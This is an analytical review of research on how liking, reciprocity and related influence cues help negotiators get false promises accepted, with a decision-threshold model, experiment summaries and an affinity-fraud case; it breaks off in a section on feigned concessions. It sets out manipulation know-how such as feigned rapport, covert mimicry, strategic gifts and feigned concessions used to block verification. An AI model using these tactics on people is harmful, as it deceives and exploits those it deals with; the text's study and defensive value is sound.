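# Cialdini's Principles of Influence as Tools of Deception in Negotiation

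## False assurances in negotiation and the five principles

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want partly different things try to agree on terms. A supplier and a buyer might negotiate over price, or an employer and a recruit over salary. Each party usually has an alternative, such as selling to another customer or staying in an old job. The best result a party can get without the deal is its outside option, and a careful negotiator accepts nothing worth less.

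To compare a deal with the outside option, a negotiator often needs facts that only the other side has. A supplier, for example, does not know how much the buyer plans to order next year. Negotiators therefore give one another assurances, which are promises or statements of fact meant to make the other side feel safe in agreeing. An assurance is false if the speaker does not intend to keep the promise or knows the statement is untrue. The party who gives a false assurance is the deceiver, and the party who receives it is the target.

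The American social psychologist Robert Cialdini wrote the best-known account of why people say yes to requests. Five of the social cues he described (liking, reciprocity, consistency, authority and scarcity) can help a deceiver persuade a target to accept a false assurance. Most of the research behind them concerns simple requests, such as a donation or a small purchase. In a negotiation, the target can also ask questions, make counter-offers and walk away, so these findings may not carry over.

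### Lies, omissions and palters

In *Fifty Shades of Deception*, a review of research on lying in negotiations, Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer define deception as any statement or behaviour, including silence, that a person uses to mislead a counterpart on purpose. By this definition, a buyer who sincerely promises to order more but then loses her own customers has broken her promise without deceiving anyone.

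*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the three main forms of deception with a negotiator whose company's sales have grown for ten years but who expects them to be flat next year. If the other side asks about next year, he can say that sales will grow, which is a lie of commission. He can also palter by saying that sales have grown consistently for ten years, which is true but intended to mislead. If the other side remarks that growth will surely continue and he doesn't correct them, he commits a lie of omission. Promises can also be used to palter. A buyer who says "We are doubling our purchasing next year" may be telling the truth but planning to do the extra purchasing elsewhere.

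Rogers and colleagues asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how often they used each form of deception. In some or most of their negotiations, 57% misled by omission, 52% paltered and 21% lied outright. The lowest available answer was "few of their negotiations", so the survey cannot show how many never lie. About a third considered their palters honest, while 5% considered their outright lies honest. Large majorities said they used each form to get a better deal.

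An experiment in the same paper tested this preference. The researchers asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and to answer a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale and a one-dollar bonus. One group could instead lie outright, for an 80% chance, and the other could palter by saying how smoothly the car drove, for a 60% chance. In the first group 55% lied, while in the second 71% paltered, even though paltering gave a lower chance of a sale than lying. The buyer was imaginary, which probably made both choices easier. The results also call for caution because Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, in 2025 after a misconduct investigation into four other papers. She denies falsifying data.

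Deception by silence depends on the target not asking about what is being hidden. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Schweitzer and Croson in which the seller of a computer knew that its hard drive was faulty. Buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault. Gaspar and colleagues add that direct questions reduced deception overall but shifted some of the remaining deception from omission to outright lying.

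### The false promise

A false promise fits awkwardly among these forms because it misstates only the speaker's intention. A lie about a hard drive misstates an existing fact that a technician could discover, but no outside evidence contradicts a false promise to order 5,000 units next spring until spring arrives. By then, the target has usually delivered her side of the bargain.

Researchers took some time to give false assurances their own category. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister (2010), in *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behaviour and Its Consequences*, note that the management scholar Roy Lewicki classed promises a negotiator will not keep as "bluffing" in his 1983 typology. Croson, Boles and Murnighan, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, likewise count empty promises as bluffing, along with empty threats, and distinguish bluffing from lying,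 which they define as making explicitly false statements.

Lewicki then began to measure what negotiators think of such tactics. In his study with Robert Robinson, 1,056 business students at Harvard and Ohio State rated 18 tactics from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more appropriate tactics, according to Ohio State University's press release *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998). The score was 5.84 for making an opening demand far above what one hopes to get and 1.99 for misrepresenting facts to support one's position.

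Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue expanded the study in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*. They had MBA students rate 30 tactics and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to rate alike. Five groups emerged: traditional competitive bargaining, attacks on an opponent's network, misrepresentation, misuse of information, and false promises. The resulting questionnaire, the SINS scale, has 16 items. False promises formed a separate group because a student's tolerance for one kind of empty promise predicted tolerance for others better than it predicted tolerance for lies about facts. The grouping does not show whether students condemn false promises more or less than lies about facts.

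Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, compare a house seller who claims to be in no hurry, though she must move within weeks, with one who claims the house is sound, though she knows of a hidden plumbing fault. Both lie, and both lies may cost the buyer the same sum, yet most people admire the first seller as shrewd and condemn the second. American courts draw a similar line and do not generally treat a party's true settling point as a "material fact". Dees and Cramton find the distinction hard to justify and suggest that it stems from trust. Negotiators cannot verify each other's settling points, so they cannot count on honesty about them, and in practice they feel little duty to offer honesty they cannot expect in return.

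A false promise, like the seller's urgency, concerns a state of mind that the other side cannot inspect. But the seller's urgency does not change what the house is worth to the buyer, whereas the supplier is giving a discount in exchange for the promised orders. In that respect the false promise is more like the bad plumbing, and the law partly treats it that way. Dees and Cramton note that fraud law in most American states covers some false statements of intention, under the name of promissory fraud.

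Deceivers may still find such promises easy to excuse. Gaspar and colleagues report that people judge it more permissible to misrepresent "elastic" information, which is uncertain and open to interpretation, than to misrepresent hard facts. Plans for next year are very elastic, and a buyer can partly convince herself that the orders might come.

The evidence that the tactic helps negotiators is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the experiments that Gaspar and colleagues review, negotiators whose deception went undetected did better than honest ones, but those who were caught often did worse, because their counterparts rejected offers or punished them even when doing so left the counterparts worse off. The advantage is hard to find outside single experimental deals. In *How SINS ful Are You?*, a summary of the SINS study of 762 students, the mediator Pollack reports very little sign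 that students who were willing to endorse the tactics had any advantage in bargaining. Hinterhuber and Khan surveyed 310 British sales professionals for *Antecedents and performance consequences of unethical negotiation behavior in sales* and found that unethical negotiating did not raise financial performance. Neither result isolates false promises, and a survey cannot separate the effects of deception from those of the deceivers' other habits.

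Detection also works differently for false assurances. A lie about a hard drive may never be discovered, while everyone can see that the spring orders have not arrived. But the supplier cannot tell whether the buyer lied or her plans changed, so the buyer has an excuse. By then, the supplier has also lost the simplest way to punish her, which is to refuse the deal.

Negotiators are more likely to deceive when they expect others to accept deception. Mason, Wiley and Ames, in *From belief to deceit*, asked American MBA students which of three views of negotiation was closest to their own, and what share of their classmates would pick each. On average, the students guessed that 33% saw negotiation as a game in which deception is natural. The actual share was 18% according to the paper's text and 10% according to a table. In later studies, participants led to believe that deception was widely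 accepted deceived more. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, reported in 2016 on a study that found a similar pattern for false promises. Americans who imagined negotiating with a Chinese company became more willing than Chinese participants to make such promises, and the researchers suspected that stereotypes about Chinese firms' ethics were the reason.

### Why promises should persuade little, and why they persuade anyway

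Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. A spoken promise of future orders is cheap talk unless a contract, concern for reputation or conscience gives the speaker a reason to keep it.

The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number. The sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, which measures the conflict of interest. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would inflate them, so only coarse messages are credible. With b = 0.1, the most informative outcome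 has just two messages, which amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Once b reaches one quarter, messages carry no information, and the receiver does best to ignore them.

Suppose that 45% of buyers who promise a supplier large orders mean it. Sincere and insincere buyers both want the discount, and neither group loses anything by making the promise, so all of them will make it. A supplier who hears it therefore learns nothing about which kind of buyer she faces, and her estimate of the chance that the buyer is sincere should stay at 45%.

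Assurances become somewhat more credible when the two sides' interests overlap or when lying could hurt the liar, for example by putting future dealings at risk. In *Tactics, Contextual-Situational Factors and Business Negotiators' Choices*, Tompos and Ablonczy-Mihályka (2016) surveyed 250 Hungarian business negotiators, and 54% said their use of questionable tactics depended on whether they wanted a single deal or a long relationship. In the researchers' earlier interviews, negotiators who wanted a lasting relationship said they did not bluff. A target can learn something from a promise if she knows which kind of deal her counterpart wants, but often she does not.

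People nevertheless believe a great deal of cheap talk. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory, which he set out in 2014. He argues that listeners accept what they hear and don't consider that it might be a lie unless something prompts them to: an apparent motive to deceive, a suspicious manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from somebody else. Levine regards this habit as sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time, and communication would be unbearably slow if everyone verified everything. The habit does let an occasional liar succeed, and even people who become suspicious are poor at telling lies from truths by watching the speaker.

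Negotiation is a hard case for this theory because the motive to deceive is obvious. A supplier knows that the buyer wants a lower price, so by Levine's own list of triggers she should be suspicious. The MBA students who considered a third of their classmates gamers were suspicious in this general way. But people can distrust negotiators as a group and still completely trust the pleasant, well-prepared person across the table. A deceiver therefore only needs to keep the target from doubting a particular promise, or to make agreeing seem right despite the doubt.

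### Cialdini's account of compliance

Cialdini's *Influence* (1984) explains agreement by mental shortcuts. It opens with an experiment in which a turkey hen cares for chicks that make a "cheep-cheep" sound and attacks a stuffed polecat, her natural enemy. When the polecat contains a recorder that plays the sound, she gathers it beneath her. She is responding to the sound alone, which nearly always comes from a chick. Cialdini argues that people do something similar when they lack the time, energy or knowledge to think a decision through. They rely on a single feature of the situation that is usually reliable, such as an expert's endorsement, a friend's request or a limited supply. The shortcut serves them well when the feature is genuine, but anyone who can fake the feature can trigger the same response.

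*The Business of Influence*, by Rhoads and Cialdini, describes how Cialdini arrived at his list of principles. He spent a long period as a participant observer among what he calls compliance professionals, people who earn a living by getting others to agree, including salespeople, fundraisers, advertisers and negotiators. He noted which techniques they most often taught and used. The reasoning resembles natural selection. Professionals whose techniques fail will drop them or go out of business, while successful techniques are passed on to new trainees, so a technique common to many trades probably works.

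That is a good way to find techniques to test, but it is weak evidence that they work. People can keep using a technique because it takes little effort, because nobody measures its results, or because it helps with easy sales, even if it does nothing in contested ones. Rhoads and Cialdini cite experimental support, including a study by Cody and colleagues in which each of the principles helped shop assistants sell more clothes. But the purchases were small, and the shoppers had come in to look at clothes. A supplier deciding whether to cut her price for a year has more at stake and more reason to think carefully.

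Five of the principles matter most for false assurances:

- Liking: people agree more readily with those they like, and so with those who resemble them, praise them or cooperate with them.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours, gifts and concessions.
- Consistency: people who have taken a position or made a commitment feel pressure to act in line with it.
- Authority: people defer to those who seem to have expertise or rank.
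- Scarcity: people want a thing more when it is rare or about to become unavailable.

Cialdini's original list had a sixth principle, social proof, the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own. He later added a seventh, unity, the influence of a shared identity such as family or nationality. Social proof is weaker in a private negotiation because the target seldom sees what others in her position have done, and unity shares much with liking.

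None of the five principles is dishonest in itself. A buyer may be likeable, may have done the supplier a real favour and may face a real deadline. Cialdini objects to people who fake these cues. Distinguishing real cues from fake ones is less helpful with false assurances, because a deceiver can use genuine cues to support a false promise.

### A model of the decision to accept

A small calculation with invented figures illustrates where the cues can act. It leaves out much that matters in real deals, such as risk aversion and the chance to bargain further.

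A buyer asks a supplier for a discount now and promises large orders in return. The supplier estimates that the buyer will keep the promise with probability p. If the buyer keeps it, she gains G. If not, she loses L, the money she gave up in the discount. Her outside option, selling the same goods to another customer, is worth A. She may also find it unpleasant to say no, out of guilt, embarrassment or a wish not to offend. The refusal cost, r, is the monetary value she would put on that discomfort.

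Accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L to her on average, and refusing is worth A − r. She should accept when

pG − (1 − p)L > A − r.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L + A − r, so the lowest probability at which accepting is worthwhile, her belief threshold, is

p* = (L + A − r) / (G + L).

If G = $6,000, L = $4,000, A = $2,000 and r = 0, the threshold is 6,000/10,000, or 0.60. Suppose the supplier thinks the chance that the orders will come is 0.45. Accepting is then worth 0.45 × 6,000 − 0.55 × 4,000 = $500 on average, less than the $2,000 she can get elsewhere, so she refuses.

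The buyer could now try to raise her estimate from 0.45 to above 0.60, or he could leave it alone and convince her that the other customer has gone, which reduces A to zero and the threshold to 0.40. She still thinks he will probably break his word, but she accepts because an average gain of $500 now looks better than nothing. If the other customer was still there, the decision has cost her $1,500 by her own estimate of the odds. If the promise was also a lie, it has cost her $6,000, made up of the $4,000 she loses on the discount and the $2,000 she could have had from the other customer.

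Discomfort works through the same formula. With the outside option back at $2,000 and a refusal cost of $1,000, the threshold is 0.50. That alone would not change this supplier's decision, but it would change the decision of one who put the odds at 0.55. Because A and r enter the formula only through their difference, $1,000 of guilt lowers the threshold as much as an apparent $1,000 loss in alternatives, which is 0.10 in this example. If the outside option seems to have vanished and refusal also costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.30.

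A deceiver can thus win agreement by making a promise more believable or by making refusal harder, and the five principles divide between these two methods, though not cleanly. Authority mostly raises belief, since a promise seems safer from someone who appears to have the rank to carry it out. Liking also raises belief, because people tend to trust those they like, but it makes refusal more awkward too. Reciprocity mainly makes refusal harder. A supplier who has just accepted a favour from a buyer may think him no more honest than before and still feel unable to turn him down. Consistency can work either way, because a run of small kept promises makes the next one more believable, while having already agreed once makes it embarrassing to refuse later. Scarcity, usually in the form of a rival offer or a closing deadline, makes waiting or going elsewhere seem less worthwhile.

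The difference matters for research as well as for defence. Researchers who record only whether people agreed cannot tell which of these things happened. When someone buys raffle tickets after receiving a soft drink, the purchase shows that favours produce compliance, but not whether they make people believe what they hear.

The buyer's deception can still fail if the supplier checks his promise. Suppose she could find out for certain whether he means it, perhaps by asking for a signed order. With her outside option intact, she would accept in the 45% of cases where he is sincere and sell elsewhere in the rest, for an average of 0.45 × 6,000 + 0.55 × 2,000 = $3,800. Without the check she can get at most $2,000 on average, so the check is worth up to $1,800 to her. If she believes she has no alternative, she expects an average of $2,700 with the check and $500 without it, which raises the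 check's value to $2,200. The lie that lowers her threshold therefore gives her a stronger reason to verify the promise. To profit from that lie, the buyer also has to keep her from checking, with a deadline too short to allow it, a title that makes it seem unnecessary, or friendliness that makes it feel like an insult.

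## How liking makes a promise easier to believe

A buyer who plans to promise a supplier orders he will never place can try to get her to like him before he mentions any orders. He might make small talk about her family, praise her factory, point out that they grew up in the same town, or lean forward when she does. If she warms to him, she takes that as a sign that he means her well, so she asks fewer questions about the orders.

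In the threshold model, liking can raise both her belief in the promise (p) and her refusal cost (r). If it raises p from 0.45 to 0.55 and r by $1,000, she accepts, though neither change alone would have been enough.

The doubtful step is inferring good intent from warmth. The inference has some basis, because people do treat their friends better. *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other*, Nadler and Shestowsky's review of research on electronic bargaining, cites a finding that negotiators want an equal split with a friend but the larger share against a stranger. But the supplier feels her own liking for the buyer, which is little evidence of his feelings for her. An insincere buyer can be as pleasant as a sincere one, so by the cheap-talk argument his manner should not change her estimate of his intent at all.

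People seem to like a flatterer even when they know he wants something. In *Influence*, Cialdini describes an experiment in which men heard comments about themselves from someone they knew needed a favour. They liked him best when he offered only praise, whether or not it was accurate. The experiment measured liking, however, so it does not show that people are more likely to believe a flatterer's promises.

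### Small talk before a deal

The best-known bargaining experiments on rapport, the feeling of being in tune with another person, used email. Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues (1999), in *Long and Short Routes to Success in Electronically-Mediated Negotiations*, paired some students with a counterpart from their own business school and others with one from a rival school. Half first exchanged photographs and short biographies and got to know each other by email. Nadler and Shestowsky report that pairs from different schools failed to reach a deal 29% of the time without this introduction and 6% of the time with it. Pairs from the same school failed 7% to 8% of the time with or without it, so belonging to the same school helped about as much as a friendly exchange.

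In *Schmooze or Lose*, Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2002) replaced the written introduction with a short telephone call. Half of the pairs chatted about personal matters before negotiating by email. These pairs felt more rapport and got better results, and their plans for the negotiation were more trusting but no less ambitious. The benefit may be limited, though, because Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2000) reported in a working-paper version that it appeared mainly in pairs of one man and one woman.

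Nadler then ran a similar experiment with law students at different universities, who negotiated the sale of a car. After a five-minute call, 9% of pairs failed to agree, compared with nearly 40% of pairs who had not spoken. In 64% of the failures without a call, the last offer would have left both sides better off than no deal. That was not true of any of the failures after a call. Nadler had also worked on the earlier study, so this was a successful but not independent replication.

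In *Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology* (2003), Nadler argues that small talk during the calls made the students see the negotiation as more cooperative and trust each other's intentions. The students who had chatted also rated their counterparts as more skilled, accomplished and perceptive. A supplier influenced in the same way might think a buyer more willing and more able to deliver the promised orders, even if the promise was false. But nobody in these experiments made a promise they planned to break, and the students who trusted each other were usually right to do so.

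The results may also depend on the medium. Email removes the smiles and tones of voice through which people usually build rapport, and none of the three experiments included a face-to-face group, so the introductions may only have made up for that loss. Nadler and Shestowsky describe an experiment by McGinn and Keros in which people haggled over a lamp. Friends cooperated more than strangers by telephone or email, but there was no difference face to face.

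The last step in the sequence, that a target who feels warmly asks fewer questions, has little direct support here. Nadler's students exchanged more information after chatting. But most of it concerned their priorities, and a supplier can discuss delivery dates without asking for proof that the buyer has customers for 5,000 units. Openness can also help a deceiver. Nadler and Shestowsky compare two studies that used the same trading game, in which each side privately knew what the goods were worth to it. Strangers told each other their true values in 4% of cases, and classmates did so in 26%. If only one side is honest in such an exchange, the dishonest side learns the worst price the other would accept.

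Some evidence also comes from real disputes. Nadler cites a study by Johnston and Waldfogel of thousands of civil lawsuits, which ended sooner and went to trial less often when the opposing lawyers had faced each other before. Johnston and Waldfogel think such lawyers learn to communicate accurately. But lawyers who expect to meet again also have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to trust each other regardless of liking.

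### Mimicry

Mimicry is a subtler cue because the target doesn't notice it. In *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2007) gave some MBA students a note minutes before a negotiation. It advised them to copy their counterpart's mannerisms, such as rubbing the face or leaning back in the chair, subtly enough that the other person would not notice. None of the people they copied noticed.

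In one of the two experiments, pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could pay no more than $500,000 and the seller would take no less than $553,000, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller planned to sail around the world and would need a job afterwards, while the buyer needed managers, so a lower price plus a job could satisfy both. When the buyer mimicked the seller, 10 of 15 pairs found such a deal, compared with 2 of 16 without mimicry.

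The seller in this exercise takes less money now in return for a job later, much as the supplier gives a discount in return for future orders. A buyer who did not intend to hire anyone could have made the same offer and copied the seller's gestures in the same way. Maddux and colleagues did not test such a buyer, and they explain the result differently. In their view, mimicry made sellers trust the buyer enough to reveal why they were selling, which let the buyer design a deal around their needs. A dishonest buyer could use the same information to choose which promise to make.

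Sellers reported more trust in buyers who said they had mimicked more. Mimicry did not predict how much rapport the sellers felt or how much they liked negotiating with the buyer, so it may produce trust without much conscious liking. The evidence that trust helped produce the deals is weak, because the researchers had only 31 pairs and asked about trust after the negotiation, when sellers who had just made a good deal had a new reason to trust the buyer.

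The other experiment was a job negotiation over eight issues with 52 pairs. Pairs in which one person mimicked the other earned about 12,500 points between them, compared with 11,700 in pairs where nobody did. Most of the extra points went to the mimics, while the people they copied did no worse than usual. Candidates who mimicked gained an average of 500 points and recruiters 820, but these gains were small compared with the normal variation between negotiators, and Maddux and colleagues report tests of them only after adjusting for the opponent's score. In their third negotiation, where 56 pairs had only a price to settle, mimicry had no significant effect.

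### When friendliness costs money

Friendly buyers can even do worse when price is the only issue. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019) wrote to 775 people selling used iPhones on Craigslist, an American classifieds site. Every message offered 80% of the asking price, in either warm or firm wording. About 31% of sellers in each group agreed to lower their price. Those who did gave the firm buyer 75% of the requested discount and the warm buyer 66%. The paper gives this difference as $35 a phone, which looks too high. The average asking price was $435, so the requested discount was about $87, and 9% of that is roughly $8.

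The effect was larger in the laboratory, where pairs haggled by online chat over an antique sugar bowl. The researchers told every buyer to open at $250. Warm buyers paid $397 on average, and firm buyers paid $347. The researchers left out 28 of the 98 pairs, 17 of them because the software failed. The gap opened early, when sellers replied more politely to the warm opening but asked for $57 more. Independent readers judged the warm buyers less dominant, and Jeong and colleagues suggest that sellers therefore expected them to give way. Other participants who read the opening messages expected the warm ones to win bigger discounts, so negotiators may well keep writing them.

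Francesca Gino is an author of this paper too. Harvard's case against her concerns other papers, from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020 (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Her three co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in Gino's papers, that she collected none of the data for this paper's four studies. They announced an independent audit in November 2023, but in July 2026 the project's page still linked only to the audit plan. The judge who ruled for Harvard in November 2026 did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*).

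If the results hold, they conflict less with the small-talk experiments than they seem to. Sellers of the sugar bowl enjoyed dealing with warm buyers no more than with firm ones, so the polite wording apparently made buyers look easier to beat without making them better liked. A five-minute conversation about each other's lives is different from a polite opening offer, and the tasks differed too. Nadler's students could walk away from a deal that would have helped them both, and the buyer and seller of the petrol station could miss a trade that neither had thought of. Rapport can prevent such failures. In a haggle over one price, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, and nearly everyone agrees in the end, so there are few failures for rapport to prevent.

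Program on Negotiation's *Relationships in Negotiation* quotes the negotiation scholar G. Richard Shell as saying that rapport "will not and should not" give one side a significant bargaining advantage. That is a fair reading of the evidence when both sides mean what they say. It is less reassuring to someone facing a false promise, because a deceiver can profit without haggling well. A buyer who gets a $4,000 discount by promising orders he will never place can concede a little on price and still profit, so he needs rapport only to get the supplier to agree.

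### Feigned friendship and affinity fraud

None of these experiments had one participant make a false promise to another. The phone study came closest, since the researchers wrote as a fictitious buyer and never meant to buy anything. Warm wording did not make sellers more willing to offer this buyer a discount. But sellers lose almost nothing by replying to a message, so they had little need to decide whether they believed it.

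Negotiators have long used friendliness as a tactic. Nadler recommends small talk to lawyers, comparing it to a rug merchant's insistence that customers sit down for tea before they discuss business. The merchant's hospitality may be sincere. Feigned friendship differs only in intent, which makes it hard to challenge and easy to excuse. A supplier who later discovers that the buyer lied about the orders can point to the promise, but she can hardly complain that the buyer asked about her children. Fulmer, Barry and Long found in *Lying and Smiling* (2009) that people consider it more acceptable to fake an emotion in a negotiation than to misrepresent facts.

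The clearest cases of liking making a false promise believable come from investment fraud. In affinity fraud, a swindler belongs to, or pretends to belong to, a group whose members already trust one another, such as a congregation, an immigrant community or a profession, and targets those members. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warns that such swindlers often first win over a respected leader, who then recommends the investment in good faith and may also lose money.

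In 2012 the SEC charged Ephren Taylor, a minister's son who called himself a "social capitalist", with running an $11 million Ponzi scheme, in which money from new investors pays the returns of earlier ones. Taylor toured churches, many of them African-American, and told their members that their savings would support small businesses and charitable causes. According to the SEC, he spent hundreds of thousands of dollars of investors' money on promoting his books and public image and funding his wife's singing career. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in 2015 a federal court sentenced him to nearly 20 years in prison.

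Taylor's scheme, unlike the experiments, involved false promises and people who lost money by believing them. It also resembles the finding by Moore and colleagues that students from the same school needed no introduction. A churchgoer who hears a fellow Christian speak in her own church may feel she already knows him, and asking for audited accounts could feel like an accusation. But a criminal case has no comparison group. Some investors may have cared mainly about the returns, and a pastor who lets a visitor address his congregation gives him authority as well as friendship. The churchgoers also did not bargain over terms, as a supplier would, but only accepted or refused an offer Taylor had already written.

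## How reciprocity turns favours and feigned concessions into an obligation

A buyer can make a supplier feel that she owes him something even if she does not much like him. He might pay an outstanding invoice early, take her to lunch, or drop a demand she had been resisting. In 1960 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that people everywhere follow a norm of reciprocity, which obliges them to accept and return favours. In a negotiation, the norm applies to gifts, which are outside the deal, and to concessions, in which a party retreats from an earlier demand.

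Neither the favour nor the feigned concession is good evidence that the buyer will place the orders he promises, since a buyer who plans to cheat the seller out of a $4,000 discount can afford a $50 lunch as easily as an honest one can. Both work mainly by raising the refusal cost (r).

### Unrequested favours

Dennis Regan's 1971 study is the classic experiment on reciprocity. Students thought they were rating works of art alongside another student, who in fact worked for Regan. During a break, this partner left the room and came back either with two soft drinks, one for the student, or with nothing. Later he asked the student to buy raffle tickets at 25 cents each. According to The Copywriter Club's *Reciprocity*, a lesson from a marketing course, students who had received a drink bought about twice as many tickets as those who had not, and they usually spent more than the drink was worth.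 Among students who received no drink, those who liked the partner more bought more tickets, but liking made no significant difference among those who received one.

People may return a favour only to avoid looking ungrateful. *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999) tested this by doing a small favour for some of its 166 students and then making a request. Some students expected the person who had done the favour to learn whether they complied, and others did not. The favour increased compliance in both cases, though compliance was higher when the other person would know. Part of the discomfort of refusing therefore seems to come from the target's own conscience, and a negotiator who refuses by email won't escape it entirely.

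Some of the effect may come from a good mood rather than a sense of debt. Before Christmas 2012, students in the French town of Lorient offered passers-by a piece of cake and then asked them to watch some bags. Of 40 people who took cake, 37 agreed, compared with 13 of 40 who were not offered any. When a different student, who seemed to have nothing to do with the cake, made the request, 28 of 40 agreed, although they owed her nothing. The higher figure for the student who had given the cake suggests that debt mattered too.

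The obligation also has limits. Burger and colleagues (1997) found the effect only when the request followed soon after the favour, and Boster and colleagues (2001) found none when the request was antisocial. Above all, the stakes in these experiments were tiny. A soft drink that leads people to buy a few extra raffle tickets may do little to persuade a supplier to give a discount of thousands of dollars out of her own money.

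### Gifts to people who spend someone else's money

Many negotiators bargain with someone else's money. A sales manager who accepts lunch from a buyer enjoys the meal herself and would be embarrassed to refuse him a discount, but the discount comes out of her employer's revenue. If she cares half as much about the firm's money as about her own, she will give up almost $2,000 of it to avoid discomfort she would pay $1,000 to escape.

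Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, studied this situation in the laboratory. One student, the decision maker, chose between two products for another student, the client, and received the same wage whichever she chose. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Before she chose, one of the two producers could either keep a token or send it to her, which doubled it. He decided before knowing how good his product was, so she could not infer its quality from the gift. In the main version, neither the producers nor the client found out what she had picked, and the students changed partners after every round, so she had nothing to gain by returning the favour.

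In the working-paper version, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) report that decision makers who could not receive gifts picked the product their client preferred 92% of the time. These decision makers chose a plainly inferior product in fewer than 10% of cases, whereas those who had received a gift from its producer chose it in almost 50%. When a producer could have sent a gift but did not, decision makers chose its product less than 60% of the time even when it was the better one, instead of more than 90%. So an honest seller who brings no gift may lose sales where gifts are customary.

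This is unusually clear evidence that a favour can influence a decision without changing what anyone believes. The decision makers could see that the giver's product was worse, and they understood why he had sent the gift. When students bought for themselves instead of for a client, gifts had less effect, and none if the giver's product was much worse.

Telling the client about the gift and the choice, an obvious remedy, barely changed what decision makers did. Tripling the gift reduced how often they favoured the giver from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt argue that people expect a producer to send a gift worth that much to the recipient, and that they reward a favour less when they expected it. A share of the client's profits made decision makers more careful, but only 30% of clients offered one. When a client could have shared the profits but didn't, decision makers picked a much worse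 product from a gift giver almost 70% of the time.

The experiments involved 740 students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), and the gifts were worth little. In an interview for that article, Schmidt described larger gifts from a chemical company where his father worked. The company invited the people who chose fertilisers and pesticides for farmers to the Cologne carnival and paid for their hotel and entertainment. Schmidt gave no figures for what they bought afterwards. A buyer making a false promise could offer the same hospitality to a supplier's sales manager, who might then feel ungrateful asking for a signed order.

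### Concessions that call for a concession

A negotiator can also create a debt without giving anything, by asking for too much and then for less. Cialdini and colleagues showed this in 1975 by stopping 72 students on an American campus. They asked one group to accompany young offenders on a trip to the zoo, unpaid, and 17% agreed. They asked a second group to work as unpaid counsellors for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% agreed when the researchers then asked for the zoo trip instead, as *The Door in the Face Technique*, by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recounts. The researchers described the counselling job to a third group but asked only for the zoo trip, and 25% agreed. The contrast between the two requests therefore explains little of the increase. Cialdini argues that the students saw the smaller request as a concession and felt obliged to make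 one in return.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Germany and got compliance rates close to the original ones. Their sample of 410 people on the University of Cologne campus was much larger than the original, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*.

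If a concession creates the debt, people should owe it only to the person who conceded. An experiment in *To comply or not comply* (1975) fits this prediction. The researchers asked 32 people to answer 50 questions, a request large enough to ensure that they refused. A different organisation then asked the same people to answer 30 questions, and 22% agreed, compared with 33% of people who had received no earlier request. Refusing one organisation did not make people more willing to agree to another's smaller request, and may have made them less willing.

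Guilt about refusing to help young offenders may still explain part of the original result. In two studies by Tusing and Dillard (2000), people judged such exchanges to be more like helping than bargaining. But the technique also works in ordinary selling. Ebster and Neumayr (2008) offered walkers at a hut in the Austrian Alps two pounds of cheese for eight euros and, if they declined, one pound for four. More people bought the single pound after declining the larger offer than when it was the only offer. However, the walkers could only accept or decline, and nobody haggled over the price.

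In a negotiation, the equivalent is an extreme opening demand. A buyer asks for 30% off, lets the supplier protest, and comes down to the 15% he was aiming for from the start. The supplier then feels she should concede something too, perhaps by taking his word about next year's orders. Negotiators generally regard such openings as fair play, and the buyer has at least given up something, since he would gladly have taken 30%.

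### Feigned concessions

A feigned concession involves no sacrifice, because the negotiator gives up something he never wanted. It works best on what researchers call a common-value issue, where both sides want the same outcome but at least one of them doesn't know it. Suppose the supplier and the buyer both want delivery in March. If the buyer finds this out first, he can say that he needs the goods in January, argue for a while, and then "give way" on March in exchange for a lower price.

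O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found this tactic in 28% of the negotiations in a laboratory simulation. They distinguished an active and a passive form. In the active form, a negotiator misstates what he wants, as the buyer does when he asks for January. In the passive form, the other side makes a favourable offer on the shared issue and he hides that it suits him. For example, the supplier might assume that he wants January and offer a discount if he'll wait until March, and he accepts with a sigh. He has said nothing false, so she will find no lie if she later checks his words against the facts.

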